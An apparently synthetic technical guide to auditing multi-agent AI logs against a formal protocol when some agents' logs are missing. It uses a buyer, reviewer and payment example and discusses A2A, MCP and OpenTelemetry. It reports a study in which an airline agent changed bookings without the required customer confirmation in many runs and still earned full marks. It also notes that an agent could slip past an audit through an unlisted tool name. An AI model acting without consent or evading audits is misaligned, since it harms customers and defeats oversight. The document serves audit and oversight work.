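# Checking Multi-Agent AI Logs Against a Protocol When Some Agents' Logs Are Missing

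## Background: agents, protocols and missing logs

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools and exchanging messages with other programs. When agents from different organisations work together, the organisations have to agree on a protocol, which specifies what messages the agents may send and in what order. An auditor who later checks whether the agents followed the protocol depends on their logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. Deloitte counted audit trails that cover complete sequences of agent actions among the essentials.

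When agents have several owners, an auditor can't count on getting a complete set of logs, because each owner keeps its own and some cannot or will not hand them over. Computer scientists who study distributed systems (programs on separate machines that cooperate by sending messages) have an exact method for checking the logs that are available. It deletes the agents without logs from the protocol and tests whether the remaining logs fit what is left. The method has been proved correct, but with conventional software in mind, and its main example is a message broker for connected devices. How much of it carries over to AI agents is a separate question. The example of a small purchase shows what is at stake.

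### A purchase with an unlogged reviewer

A buyer agent, b, needs approval from a reviewer agent, r, before it can make a purchase. A third party runs r. The buyer first sends "ask" to r. If r approves, it sends "ok" to b and then "clear" to the payment agent, p. After that, b sends "pay" to p, and p sends "paid" back to b. If r rejects the purchase, it sends "refuse" to b and the run ends. The auditor has the logs of b and p but none from r.

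```
          b                 r                 p
          |------ask------->|                 |
either    |<-------ok-------|                 |
          |                 |-----clear------>|
          |----------------pay--------------->|
          |<---------------paid---------------|
or        |<-----refuse-----|                 |
```

Each vertical line, called a lifeline, represents one agent in the protocol, and time runs down the page. An arrow stands for a message and has an event at each end. *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2022) calls an event an "action" and defines it as a lifeline, a direction mark ("!" for sending, "?" for receiving) and a message. For example, b!ask means that b sends "ask", and r?ask means that r receives it. The six messages in the purchase make twelve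 events, five for b, four for r and three for p. An interaction is the same protocol written as a formal term, which a program can read.

A local trace is the ordered list of events in one agent's log. Its order is trustworthy as long as one clock stamped all the entries and none are missing. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues, 2025) assumes both. It also assumes that messages carry something like a session number, so that the events of one purchase do not get mixed up with those of the next. A multi-trace is a collection of local traces, one per agent. It does not record the order of events at different agents relative to each other.

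For the purchase, the protocol permits each agent two complete local traces:

| Agent | Log available | If r approves | If r refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, buyer | yes | b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, b?paid | b!ask, b?refuse |
| r, reviewer | no | r?ask, r!ok, r!clear | r?ask, r!refuse |
| p, payment agent | yes | p?clear, p?pay, p!paid | no events |

The entry for p is stricter than it may look. The protocol as drawn requires p to receive "clear" before "pay", but the two messages come from different senders, and on a real network "pay" could arrive first. A log with "pay" first would count as a breach even if b and r had done everything properly.

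### Why the auditor cannot simply merge the logs

Sorting the entries of two logs by timestamp doesn't reliably give the order in which the events happened, because physical clocks are never perfectly accurate. Lamport (1978) explained this problem in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. If b's log puts b!pay at three seconds past ten and p's log puts p?clear at four seconds past, an error of more than a second in either clock could reverse their order. Lamport therefore defined "happened before" without using clocks. One event happened before another if both belong to the same process and the first comes earlier there, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction, and the run then doesn't determine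 which came first. Lamport later traced the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about the order of two events.

The approved purchase has ten events. Most of them form a single chain, but after r sends "ok", two pairs of events happen independently. In one pair, b receives "ok" and sends "pay". In the other, r sends "clear" and p receives it. The two pairs can interleave in six ways, so there are six possible global orders. All six are equally correct and leave the same three logs, so an auditor who picks one by timestamp adds a detail that the evidence does not contain.

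In Lamport's remedy, every process keeps a counter, stamps each outgoing message with its value, and on receiving a message moves its own counter past the stamp. Sorting events by these counters never puts an effect before its cause. But it also orders concurrent events, and another valid set of counters could order them differently. The agents must attach the stamps during the run, because an auditor cannot add them afterwards.

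Even with accurate clocks, a log sorted by sending time can make an agent's decision look wrong, because agents decide based on what has reached them. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of coding agents in which a TestRunner reports on a patch and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer learns that the tests have passed. A later test fails, but the Committer merges the patch before the message about the failure arrives. In a single log sorted by sending time, the failure appears before the merge, so the Committer seems to have ignored it, even though it followed the rule given the information it had.

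When a log is missing, the auditor loses some of the order along with the events. In the purchase, b!ask happened before p?clear, but only r's log shows this, by recording that r received the request and then sent the clearance. If r had cleared the payment before b asked, the logs of b and p could look the same as in a proper run.

### Checking during the run and checking afterwards

This kind of work is called runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The paper contrasts it with model checking, which examines every run that a model of the system allows and therefore needs such a model. Runtime verification examines only runs that took place, and can treat the system as a black box. That suits an auditor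 who cannot see inside r or b and cannot predict what a language model will do. However, the verdict applies only to the run in the logs, so even a hundred purchases that follow the protocol do not prove that b is incapable of paying without approval.

Leucker and Schallhart had already considered a case close to the auditor's. They observed that software was coming to resemble autonomous agents acting under contracts, and that one task of verification would be to check whether each party did what it had agreed to.

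A monitor can check a system online, while it runs, or offline, from a recording. Bollig's approach is online. The Committer evaluates a condition when it makes its decision and can hold back the merge if the condition fails. An offline check comes too late to hold anything back, but it is independent of the agents' operation because it needs no code inside them beyond whatever wrote the logs. An auditor can also repeat it with a corrected protocol or with a log that turns up late.

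### Why logs go missing

*Efficient Interaction-Based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems with Lifeline Removal* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2024) attributes gaps in observation to "technical or legal reasons", and mentions missing monitoring devices, malfunctions and synchronisation failures. Even when everybody cooperates, one agent's log may end before another's, because without a common clock nobody can stop the recording on all machines at the same instant.

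AI agents' logs can also be missing for a technical reason. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 90 studies of agent logs, distinguish two ways of producing them. In the first, developers build logging into the agent's own runtime, with wrappers, callbacks or hooks around its calls to models and tools. Only whoever runs the agent can do this. In the second, a recorder intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and the outside. A gateway log contains less, but checking message order requires only the messages, so it could stand in for the agent's own log. It covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so a recorder that b's operator controls will not pick up what r sends to p.

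In the older literature, confidentiality comes closest to a general legal reason for missing logs. Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez point out in *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems* that every transfer of a trace may expose its contents, and that a central monitor which collects all the traces gives attackers a single target.

Some operators probably object to sharing raw agent logs for commercial reasons. This is an inference from what the logs contain. According to Wang and colleagues, they may include prompts and responses, the arguments of tool calls, and plans or rationales, so sharing them would reveal a fair part of how the product works. An auditor might get more cooperation by asking only for a list such as r?ask, r!ok, r!clear, which is all the check requires and reveals almost nothing about how r reaches its decisions.

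An agent is unlogged if the auditor does not have its local trace, whatever the reason. The check treats all unlogged agents alike, but the auditor does not have to. For example, a reviewer whose disk failed leaves the same gap in the multi-trace as one whose operator declined to answer, but the two may call for different follow-up.

### Where the method comes from

The method combines two older lines of work, message sequence charts and runtime verification. A message sequence chart is the diagram with vertical lifelines, which telecommunications engineers first used to supplement a specification language called SDL. According to the SDL Forum's *History of SDL and MSC*, Ekkart Rudolph of Siemens proposed it as a standard in 1989, and it became a separate standard in 1992. The version that the telecommunications agency ITU (2011) lists as in force dates from February 2011. Runtime verification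 grew out of model checking, and its practitioners have mostly written their requirements as temporal logic formulas. Erwan Mahe, Boutheina Bannour, Christophe Gaston, Arnault Lapitre and Pascale Le Gall, at the research institute CEA List and the engineering school CentraleSupélec near Paris, wrote the requirements as message sequence charts instead.

Their first check for multi-traces appeared in *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2020). The algorithm steps through the protocol and crosses off matching events in the logs, so it does not need to reconstruct a global log first. The group verified the correctness proof with the proof assistant Coq and implemented the algorithm in a tool called HIBOU. The algorithm assumed complete logs, and the paper uses a two-event example to show what happens when a log is incomplete. Agent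 a sends a message m to agent b. The recording at a stops just before the sending, but the recording at b runs long enough to catch the receipt. The log at a is then empty, and the log at b contains only the receipt, b?m. The algorithm returns a failure, although a slightly longer recording at a would have made the logs match the protocol.

Such a verdict conflicts with a principle that Leucker and Schallhart call impartiality, under which a monitor should not report a violation while some continuation of the run could still satisfy the requirement. As a stopgap, the 2020 paper added an "inconclusive" verdict. Mahe and colleagues properly fixed the problem in the 2022 paper with lifeline removal, which deletes an agent's events from the interaction and keeps the rest of the interaction's structure in place. They noticed that an empty log can be treated either as missing or as cut off at the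 very start, so the same operation handles both agents that nobody recorded and recordings that ended too soon. Their 2024 version adds two techniques that shorten the search. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) extends the approach to slices, which are logs that may lack their beginnings as well as their ends. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues, also at CEA List, have since recast the check for complete logs in terms of automata.

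### The question for the auditor

In the purchase, r exchanges messages only with b and p, so every event in r's missing log has a counterpart in b's or p's log. If r sent "ok", b should have logged its arrival. The auditor has some evidence about r, but all of it comes from b and p.

Checking each log against the protocol separately is not enough. Suppose b's log consists of b!ask and b?refuse, and p's of p?clear, p?pay and p!paid. The protocol permits each of these local traces, but b's comes from a refused purchase and p's from an approved one, so no single run produces both. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues call such a multi-trace locally correct, and show with a similar case that local correctness is not enough. Perhaps r sent contradictory answers, b paid after a refusal and left the payment out of its log, or p invented its entries. Even if both logs match the approved run, r may have reviewed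 the purchase carefully or approved it unread. What can the auditor conclude from the logs of b and p about whether b and p kept to the protocol, and about what r did?

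## Write the protocol in a form a program can check

The interaction has one exact meaning, whereas people can read the purchase diagram in different ways, especially its order from top to bottom. Mahe and colleagues build the interaction from single events, as one builds an arithmetic expression from numbers.

### The interaction language

The smallest terms are single events and the empty interaction, in which nothing happens. Operators combine them into larger terms. In the table, i and j stand for any terms.

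| Term | What it permits |
|---|---|
| ∅ | nothing happens |
| b!ask | this one event happens |
| strict(i, j) | all of i happens before any of j |
| seq(i, j), weak sequencing | each agent finishes its own part of i before its own part of j; events at different agents can come in either order |
| par(i, j) | i and j both happen, and their events can mix freely |
| alt(i, j) | either i or j happens, but not both |
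| loop_S(i), strict loop | i repeats any number of times, or not at all; a round ends for everyone before the next begins |
| loop_W(i), weak loop | the same, except that an agent can start the next round once it has finished its own part of the last |
| loop_P(i), parallel loop | any number of rounds run at the same time |

Strict sequencing combines a send event and a receive event into one message. For example, strict(b!ask, r?ask) means that b sends "ask" and then r receives it. Weak sequencing represents the top-to-bottom order of a sequence diagram.

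Standard sequence diagrams have only one kind of loop. Mahe, Gaston and Le Gall (2021), in *A structural operational semantics for interactions with a look at loops*, explain why an author might want more. A strict loop suits a critical procedure that must never overlap with itself, and a parallel loop suits a service that opens new sessions while old ones are still running. A weak loop suits rounds that follow one another with nothing to synchronise the agents. According to *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models*, a repeated message inside a weak loop behaves as if it passed through a queue, while a parallel loop lets copies arrive in any order. In the 2021 paper, loop_S is the weak loop and loop_X is the strict one, so the letters are worth checking when copying terms from these papers.

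In this language the purchase becomes:

```
seq( strict(b!ask, r?ask),
     alt( seq( strict(r!ok, b?ok),
          seq( strict(r!clear, p?clear),
          seq( strict(b!pay, p?pay),
               strict(p!paid, b?paid) ) ) ),
          strict(r!refuse, b?refuse) ) )
```

Each "strict" represents one of the six messages, and each "seq" puts one part of the diagram above another. The "alt" represents the choice between approval and refusal. Both branches begin with an event at r, so only r can choose, although the term does not explicitly specify which agent chooses.

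Mahe and colleagues define the meaning of a term as the set of multi-traces it accepts, and they build that set up from single events. A single event accepts only the multi-trace containing just that event. An alt accepts everything that either side accepts. A sequence accepts every multi-trace formed by taking one from each side and appending the second to the first, agent by agent. In the refused purchase, appending "refuse" to "ask" gives b the log b!ask, b?refuse. A par also combines one multi-trace from each side, but it interleaves each agent's two logs in every way that preserves the order within each. Loops apply the same steps repeatedly. The whole purchase term accepts exactly the two complete multi-traces listed earlier, one for approval and one for refusal.

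### Why strict and weak sequencing leave the same logs

Whoever writes a term has to choose between strict and seq at almost every step. If each agent has its own clock, the choice makes no difference to the check. Mahe and colleagues demonstrate this with three events, two of them at the same agent. In the purchase, b?ok, p?clear and b!pay will do. Compare these two terms:

- strict(b?ok, strict(p?clear, b!pay))
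- seq(b?ok, strict(p?clear, b!pay))

The strict version allows only the global order b?ok, p?clear, b!pay. The weak version also allows p?clear, b?ok, b!pay, because p?clear happens at a different agent and need not wait for b?ok. Both orders produce the same separate logs, with b?ok, b!pay at b and p?clear at p. Strict and weak loops give the same logs for the same reason. The distinction matters only when agents share a clock.

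So writing "strict" does not help an auditor check the order of events at two different agents. Suppose company policy says that p must have the clearance before b pays. Under the present protocol, the auditor cannot confirm this from any pair of separate logs. The protocol would need another message, say "ready", which p sends to b after receiving the clearance. Then b?ready must come before b!pay in b's log, and p?clear must come before p!ready in p's log.

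Overlooking this can lead people to rely on a review step that doesn't make any later step wait. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a workflow in which a Planner sends a plan to a human Reviewer and then, lower in the diagram, to an Executor. The Planner's part in the review ends once it has sent the plan, so it can send the plan to the Executor immediately, and the Executor may finish before the Reviewer has opened the plan. This is deliberate, since the critique only informs a final summary, but a reader of the diagram could easily mistake the review for an approval. In the purchase, b does have to wait for ok before sending pay, because b?ok and b!pay are both events at b.

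### What the order of messages leaves out

The check uses only the name of each message. The term does not restrict how much b pays or how long r takes to answer, and r's "ok" counts as an approval whether or not r looked at the request.

Steps in a protocol can happen in the right order even if one of them isn't what its name suggests. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) studied a customer-service agent for an airline whose policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes a booking. The Concordat software library enforces this order by withholding the tools that make changes until a customer's message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Sikaroudi points out that this test would accept "yes, but not that one". The order would be correct, but the customer would not have consented. Bollig and colleagues similarly give machine-checked proofs that their agents' message exchange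 cannot deadlock, but they treat every call to a language model as a closed box and prove nothing about its output.

An auditor can represent some message content in an interaction by splitting message names. For example, if purchases above a limit need a second reviewer, "ask-small" and "ask-large" can lead to different branches. This works for a few categories, but a rule that compares two arbitrary amounts needs a richer language.

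### Other ways to write a protocol

Multiparty session types also start from a global protocol and derive each participant's part from it. *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, by Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, also attaches conditions to the data. In their cash-machine example, a withdrawal must be positive and no larger than the balance. They place a monitor beside each participant, or check its program in advance, and prove that the network as a whole then follows the global protocol. This guarantee is stronger than any an audit of logs can offer, because the monitors also block bad messages. But it depends on every participant being monitored or checked, and the auditor in the purchase can neither monitor r nor check its program.

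Session types are also stricter about which protocols they accept, and the rules of Bocchi and colleagues would reject the purchase protocol. When r answers b, p does not see the answer. The rules allow this only if p's part is the same in both branches or begins in both with a message from the same sender, which then tells p which branch it is in. Here p waits for "clear" in one branch and receives nothing in the other. Having r send p a "cancel" message after a refusal would fix this, much as the authenticator in the cash-machine example reports a failed login to both the client and the server. The extra message would also help an auditor tell a refused purchase from a lost log, since without it p's log is empty in both cases.

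When a message carries a condition on data, Bocchi and colleagues require both its sender and its receiver to know every value in the condition, since otherwise one of the monitors cannot evaluate it. A rule that b may not pay p more than r approved fails this requirement if r tells only b the amount, because p's monitor has nothing to compare the payment with. An offline auditor can still check the rule if the logs record amounts, by comparing the approved sum in b's log with the payment in p's.

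Trace expressions come from research on multi-agent systems, most of it older than language-model agents. *On Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019) describes them as a compact formalism inspired by global session types and first devised for runtime verification. One advantage is that researchers have adapted them to a range of difficult cases. *Parametric Runtime Verification of Multiagent Systems*, by Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, addresses protocols whose correctness depends on the values agents exchange or on which agents take part. *Mind the Gap* adds probabilities for cases where a monitor knows that an interaction took place but did not observe it correctly. The monitor can then estimate how likely the system is to be in a given state. An auditor may find this estimate useful but cannot treat it as an exact verdict.

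With temporal logic, an auditor can state one rule at a time, for instance that b never sends "pay" without having received "ok", without describing the rest of the protocol. The rule stays valid when other parts change. Researchers have already applied such rules to AI agents. But a list of separate rules can easily leave a gap, and a rule about several agents at once raises the problem of ordering events again. Francalanza and colleagues explain that checking a general condition on the joint state of several processes can require a search through all the ways their logs might interleave. Temporal logic has a well-developed treatment of time, and metric temporal logic can express a deadline, such as payment within ten minutes of approval. One monitoring algorithm in their survey assumes closely synchronised clocks to check deadlines, although a deadline between two events in b's own log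 needs only b's clock.

Process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, often uses Petri nets. In a Petri net, tokens move between places, and an event can happen only when the places leading to it hold tokens. Analysts then compute an alignment, which matches a log with the closest run the net allows and counts the events in either one that have no match. Suppose b's log reads b!ask, b!pay, b?paid. It is one event away from the approved run, because only b?ok is missing, and three away from the refused run, which has b?refuse but not b!pay or b?paid. An exact check would report only that the log fails, whereas the alignment can also help locate the error. The count does not measure how serious the breach is, though, because the one missing event in this example is the approval. In their usual form, alignments also need a single ordered log for each case, so the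 auditor would still have to merge the logs.

An interaction is the better choice for the purchase, mainly because it comes with an exact method for missing logs. The owners of b, r and p can also look at the diagram and object to it before the audit begins.

### Protocols that are too strict or too loose

A check can only be as good as the term behind it. Suppose r is slow to answer and b sends "ask" a second time. The log at b then reads b!ask, b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, b?paid, and the check fails, although the retry did no harm. The term is too strict. To allow retries, replace strict(b!ask, r?ask) with

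```
seq( strict(b!ask, r?ask), loop_W( strict(b!ask, r?ask) ) )
```

This allows one or more requests. It still assumes that every request arrives, so to cover lost requests it would also have to allow a b!ask without a matching r?ask. If r's log turned up later, it might also show the second request arriving after r had answered, which the new term does not allow. The loop should not include "pay", because a repeated payment may charge the buyer twice.

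The purchase term has a second fault of this kind, which the background section mentioned: "pay" can overtake "clear" on the network. Larsen, Scalas and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, faced the same problem when they built monitors into network switches. In their bookshop example, one service sends a request for book details and then receives a review. A switch may see the review first, so their monitor accepts both orders and still rejects messages that break the protocol. The same tolerance is easy to write into the purchase. Put the two messages in parallel and leave the rest of the approved branch alone:

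```
seq( strict(r!ok, b?ok),
     seq( par( strict(r!clear, p?clear), strict(b!pay, p?pay) ),
          strict(p!paid, b?paid) ) )
```

Now p can receive the two messages in either order but must still receive both before it sends "paid". Par is safe here because the messages have different senders. If one agent sent both, par would also let it send them in the wrong order. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* introduces an operator for that case, the concurrent region, which relaxes the order at chosen agents and keeps it at the others.

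How much tolerance to write into the protocol depends on the network. *On Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* recommends considering what the communication platform guarantees, because extra acknowledgement messages make a protocol more complicated and reduce concurrency. If the platform delivers messages in the order in which agents sent them, a log that shows a different order is worth investigating.

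Loosening the protocol too much can hide real violations. At the extreme, an author who is tired of false alarms could write a loop around a choice among all twelve events. That term would never raise a false alarm, but it would accept any logs made of those events, including a payment that nobody requested.

A less obvious problem arises when loop_P is put around the whole purchase to let b make several purchases at once. Suppose b asks for a printer and a laptop, the reviewer approves the printer and refuses the laptop, and b buys the laptop anyway. Without item names or session numbers, b's log is b!ask, b!ask, b?ok, b?refuse, b!pay, b?paid. The parallel loop accepts this log because one approved purchase and one refused purchase can produce the same sequence. To catch the violation, the auditor has to separate the purchases by session number and then check each one against the original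 term.

Such mistakes are easier to find with test logs than by rereading the term. Mahe and colleagues tested their algorithm on logs they had altered by inserting an event, swapping two events or replacing one agent's log with its log from another run. An auditor can test the protocol in a similar way. The term is too loose if it accepts a log with b?ok removed, and too strict if it rejects a log with an ordinary retry.

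### When nobody has written the protocol down

Many AI deployments have no formal protocol. Sikaroudi reports that in almost every deployed agent framework, a rule such as the airline's is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. An auditor can start from those sentences, the contracts between the owners, and the descriptions of the tools. For the airline agent, Sikaroudi derived a protocol automatically from labels that showed which tools only look things up and which change the database. The auditor should then turn these rules into a term and get the owners to agree to it before anyone opens the logs, because an owner whose agent fails could otherwise dispute the protocol instead of the breach.

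Bollig and colleagues describe an extension in which a language model plans the workflow at run time. The plan is then the protocol, so the auditor needs a saved copy of it for each run. Logs that match the plan show only that the agents followed it. If the planner left out a required review, logs without that review will still match, so the auditor also needs a fixed set of minimum requirements that every plan must meet. Concordat contains a test that could serve as a model. When a developer extends an existing agent, the library hides the new steps and rejects the extension if the remaining steps are not a permitted run of the original. An "instant refund" tool that skips identity checks and human approval fails this test.

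Software can infer a protocol from past logs, but it cannot distinguish a common practice from a permitted one. In Sikaroudi's tests, simulated customers answered the airline agent's first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking". When the confirmation rule was only in its prompt, the agent made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. A protocol inferred from those runs would allow the agent to go straight from the customer's complaint to changing the booking, so every later breach of the same kind would pass the check.

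Keeping only the successful runs would not solve this. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Dropping rare paths would not solve it either, because these breaches were not rare, and legitimate refusals, which may be rare, could be dropped instead. Past logs are still useful for finding cases missing from the protocol, such as retries. Someone with authority over the rules then has to decide whether to allow each one.

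## Gather the logs and turn them into events

The purchase protocol consists of events such as b!ask and p?pay, but agents do not write their logs in that form. For example, b's log might contain a web request, several status updates and the sentence "Fine by me, as long as it arrives this month". Before running a check, the auditor must find out which logs exist, how complete they are and which entries correspond to which events. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because the check does not test whether its input is correct.

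### List the logs and their gaps

It is best to start from the interaction and not from the files that happen to arrive. For each lifeline, write down who runs the agent, who holds its log, what period the log covers and which clock stamped the entries. Then put the log into one of five classes:

| Class | What may be missing | Typical evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | nothing | recorder running before the first message and after the last, no gaps in entry numbers | exact check |
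| Possibly ended early | the last events | recording stopped while the purchase may still have been going on | prefix check |
| Possibly started late | the first events | recorder switched on during the run, or older entries already deleted | treat the logs as slices |
| Holed | events in the middle | missing entry numbers, a crash, sampling | needs special treatment, covered later |
| Absent | everything | no file | remove the lifeline |

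How a log is classed affects the verdict. Calling a log complete when it ended early can cause a false failure, as with the 2020 algorithm. Treating a complete log as one that ended early can hide a real fault, such as p taking the money and never sending "paid". The worst case is a hole that nobody notices. For example, if the recorder at b dropped only the entry b?ok and b's log is classed as complete, there appears to have been a payment without approval.

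The auditor needs to distinguish an empty log from a missing one. When a purchase is refused, p has no events, so an empty file from p is a complete log if the recorder was running. Suppose p's operator hands over an empty file, but b's log shows an approved and paid purchase. If the recorder was running, the two logs contradict each other and the exact check fails. If it was off, p is unlogged, so the auditor removes both p and r from the protocol, and b's log passes. The auditor should therefore ask for proof that the recorder was on, such as p's entries from other purchases around the same time.

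The inventory should also show which agents share a clock. When two agents run in one program with one recorder, the auditor knows the order of events across both agents and can run a stricter check.

### What agents' messages and logs contain

Two protocols now carry much of the traffic between agents and their surroundings, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Both define the messages that agents exchange, but each operator decides what to store. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for the stored records themselves. None of them supplies everything an auditor needs:

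| | A2A | MCP | OpenTelemetry agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | role, required, but only client or server | client name, optional and unverified | agent ID and name, if available |
| Receiver | no field in the message | server name, optional and unverified | server address, recommended |
| Message identity | message ID, required | request ID, required, but reusable | ID of the recorded operation |
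| Order | streamed updates arrive in order; status timestamps optional | none between separate requests | start and end times |
| Conversation | context and task IDs, optional for the client | no session; trace ID optional | conversation ID, if available |
| Content | required | parameters and results | only if switched on |

One agent uses A2A to delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that Google released the protocol in April 2025, that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and that more than 150 organisations support it. The agent that receives a request can answer with a single message or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own ID and a state such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". The receiving agent does not have to reveal its tools, memory, model or plans. Checking message order does not require this information, because all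 of r's events in the purchase are messages that r sends or receives.

An auditor can go wrong by reading the task state as the reviewer's decision. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, "rejected" means that the agent decided not to perform the task. A reviewer that examines a purchase and turns it down has performed its task, so the state may well be "completed", with the refusal in the result. The auditor therefore needs the result, or a statement from r's operator about how r reports a refusal.

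Each A2A task also has a message history, but under the A2A Protocol specification the agent chooses which messages to keep there, and messages from before the task began may be missing. A client that loses its connection can also miss status messages. A task history should count as incomplete unless the operator can show otherwise, and a record of the actual traffic is better evidence.

A message's role field may not be enough to identify its sender. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A data definitions, gives the field two meaningful values, one for messages from client to server and one for messages from server to client. In the purchase, b and r could both be clients of p, so "pay" and "clear" would have the same role, and the auditor would have to use p's authentication records to tell who sent each.

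MCP connects agents to tools and data. The payment agent could be an MCP server with a tool named "pay", in which case b!pay is a request to call the tool and b?paid is the response. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every response to carry the same ID as its request. But a sender can reuse an ID once the earlier request has been answered, so two requests with ID 7 may be different payments. Clients and servers report their own names, and the specification advises developers not to rely on these names for security decisions.

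The MCP release of 28 July 2026 removed the session identifier. Its announcement recommends that applications which need continuity create their own identifier and pass it along (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Without sessions, any request can go to any running copy of a server, so "clear" may reach one copy of p and "pay" another. Each copy has its own clock, so the two copies' log files together are not a local trace. The auditor has to either get an order from something the copies share, such as a database that numbers its transactions, or relax the order of p's events in the protocol.

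The same release also puts the names of the operation and the tool in the headers of MCP web requests, so a gateway can record that somebody called "pay" without opening the message. Servers reject a request whose headers don't match its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An operator could share a log of these headers without sharing the message bodies.

OpenTelemetry's basic record is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. When b calls r and waits for the answer, one span may cover both the call and the answer, and the auditor has to split it into a send event and a receive event. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation name and the AI provider in every case. Agent and conversation IDs are required only when they are available or applicable, and message content is not recorded unless the operator turns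 it on. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes the same default in the instrumentation for OpenAI's software library. With the default settings, b's log could show that r answered but not whether the answer was "ok" or "refuse".

Field names can also differ between logs. The conventions are still in development, as TrueFoundry confirms, and OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep producing the older version by default. Some projects also add their own conventions. In Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a developer complains that every program reading the logs must decode undocumented thread tags, and that one update added a tag that no existing program reads.

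Operators often store only a sample of their telemetry to save money. If b and p each keep one purchase in ten and sample independently, about one purchase in a hundred will be in both logs. The auditor should ask for the sampling settings before classifying any of these logs as complete.

### Match the messages and separate the purchases

Suppose b reaches r through A2A and p through MCP. An approved purchase could turn into events like this:

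| Entry in b's log | Event |
|---|---|
| message to r: "Please approve a printer, 180 euros" | b!ask |
| task state "submitted", then "working" | none |
| result from r: "Fine by me, as long as it arrives this month" | b?ok |
| task state "completed" | none |
| request 7 to p: call the tool "pay" | b!pay |
| response to request 7, type "complete" | b?paid |

The auditor should write these rules down before looking at how any purchase turned out, and should discard only the kinds of entry that the rules name. For example, some MCP clients first send a probe to find out which version a server supports, and Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* warns that the probe changes raw logs. The auditor can discard that exchange, but has to keep any unfamiliar message between b and p and give it a label that does not occur in the protocol, so that the check fails. Otherwise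 b could escape the audit by calling a tool with an unfamiliar name, such as "pay-express".

How the auditor should treat duplicate entries depends on their cause. A2A agents that push updates to a client may deliver the same update twice, so two receipts of "ok" can come from one sending. The auditor can then keep only the first. In MCP, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again under a new ID, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). If b sends "pay" twice for this reason, the auditor must keep both entries, because p may have taken the money twice.

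*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempts from effects. A request blocked by a safety filter belongs in the audit history even though it had no effect. If b tried to pay without approval and its own runtime stopped the request, recording b!pay would suggest that the message was sent, and leaving it out would hide the attempt. A separate label such as "pay-blocked" avoids both errors.

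Message identifiers help the auditor find gaps in the logs. In Bollig's formal model, every receipt has exactly one matching sending, while a sending may have no receipt yet because the message is still on its way. If p logged the receipt of "pay" but b's supposedly complete log contains no matching sending, then b's log is missing an entry, somebody matched the wrong messages, or one of the logs is false. The auditor cannot test b's exchange with r this way, because r's log is missing. The identifiers also ensure that both ends of a message get the same label, although the check for protocol order does not use them.

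The auditor still has to sort the events by purchase, and no standard identifier is reliable for this. In A2A, the server creates the task ID, so b's request to r and r's request to p belong to different tasks. MuleSoft, whose software routes requests between agents, describes a chain of two brokers in which each creates its own context and task IDs, and only the first broker can translate between them. Without a shared identifier, the approval of one purchase can make another look approved, as with the printer and the laptop.

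The simplest solution is an order number that the owners agree to put in every message. The next best is the trace ID, a code that programs pass along with each request so that someone can later connect their records. MCP has a standard place for it but doesn't require it. A trace ID works only if every agent passes it on. If r starts a new one when it sends "clear", p's log will show the clearance and the payment under different trace IDs, even if the purchase followed the protocol.

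### Label the free text

In conventional systems, a program usually sends a fixed code for approval, so recording b?ok means copying that code. Language-model agents can word an approval in any way, so someone has to decide whether "Fine by me, as long as it arrives this month" counts as one. The check's correctness proof is about events and does not cover this step. A wrong label gives the check an event that never happened.

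Ferrando gives an exact condition for what the labels must preserve. Let obs(t) be what remains of a run t after labelling, and let v(t) be the correct verdict on t. An exact check on the labels is possible if and only if

obs(t) = obs(t′) implies v(t) = v(t′)

for all runs t and t′ that could occur. In words, two runs that look the same after labelling must deserve the same verdict. If company policy limits payments to the approved amount, a single "ok" label violates this condition, because it covers approval of 50 euros and approval of 500. No later step in the audit can recover the difference. The same applies to conditions such as "as long as it arrives this month". If they matter, they need labels of their own.

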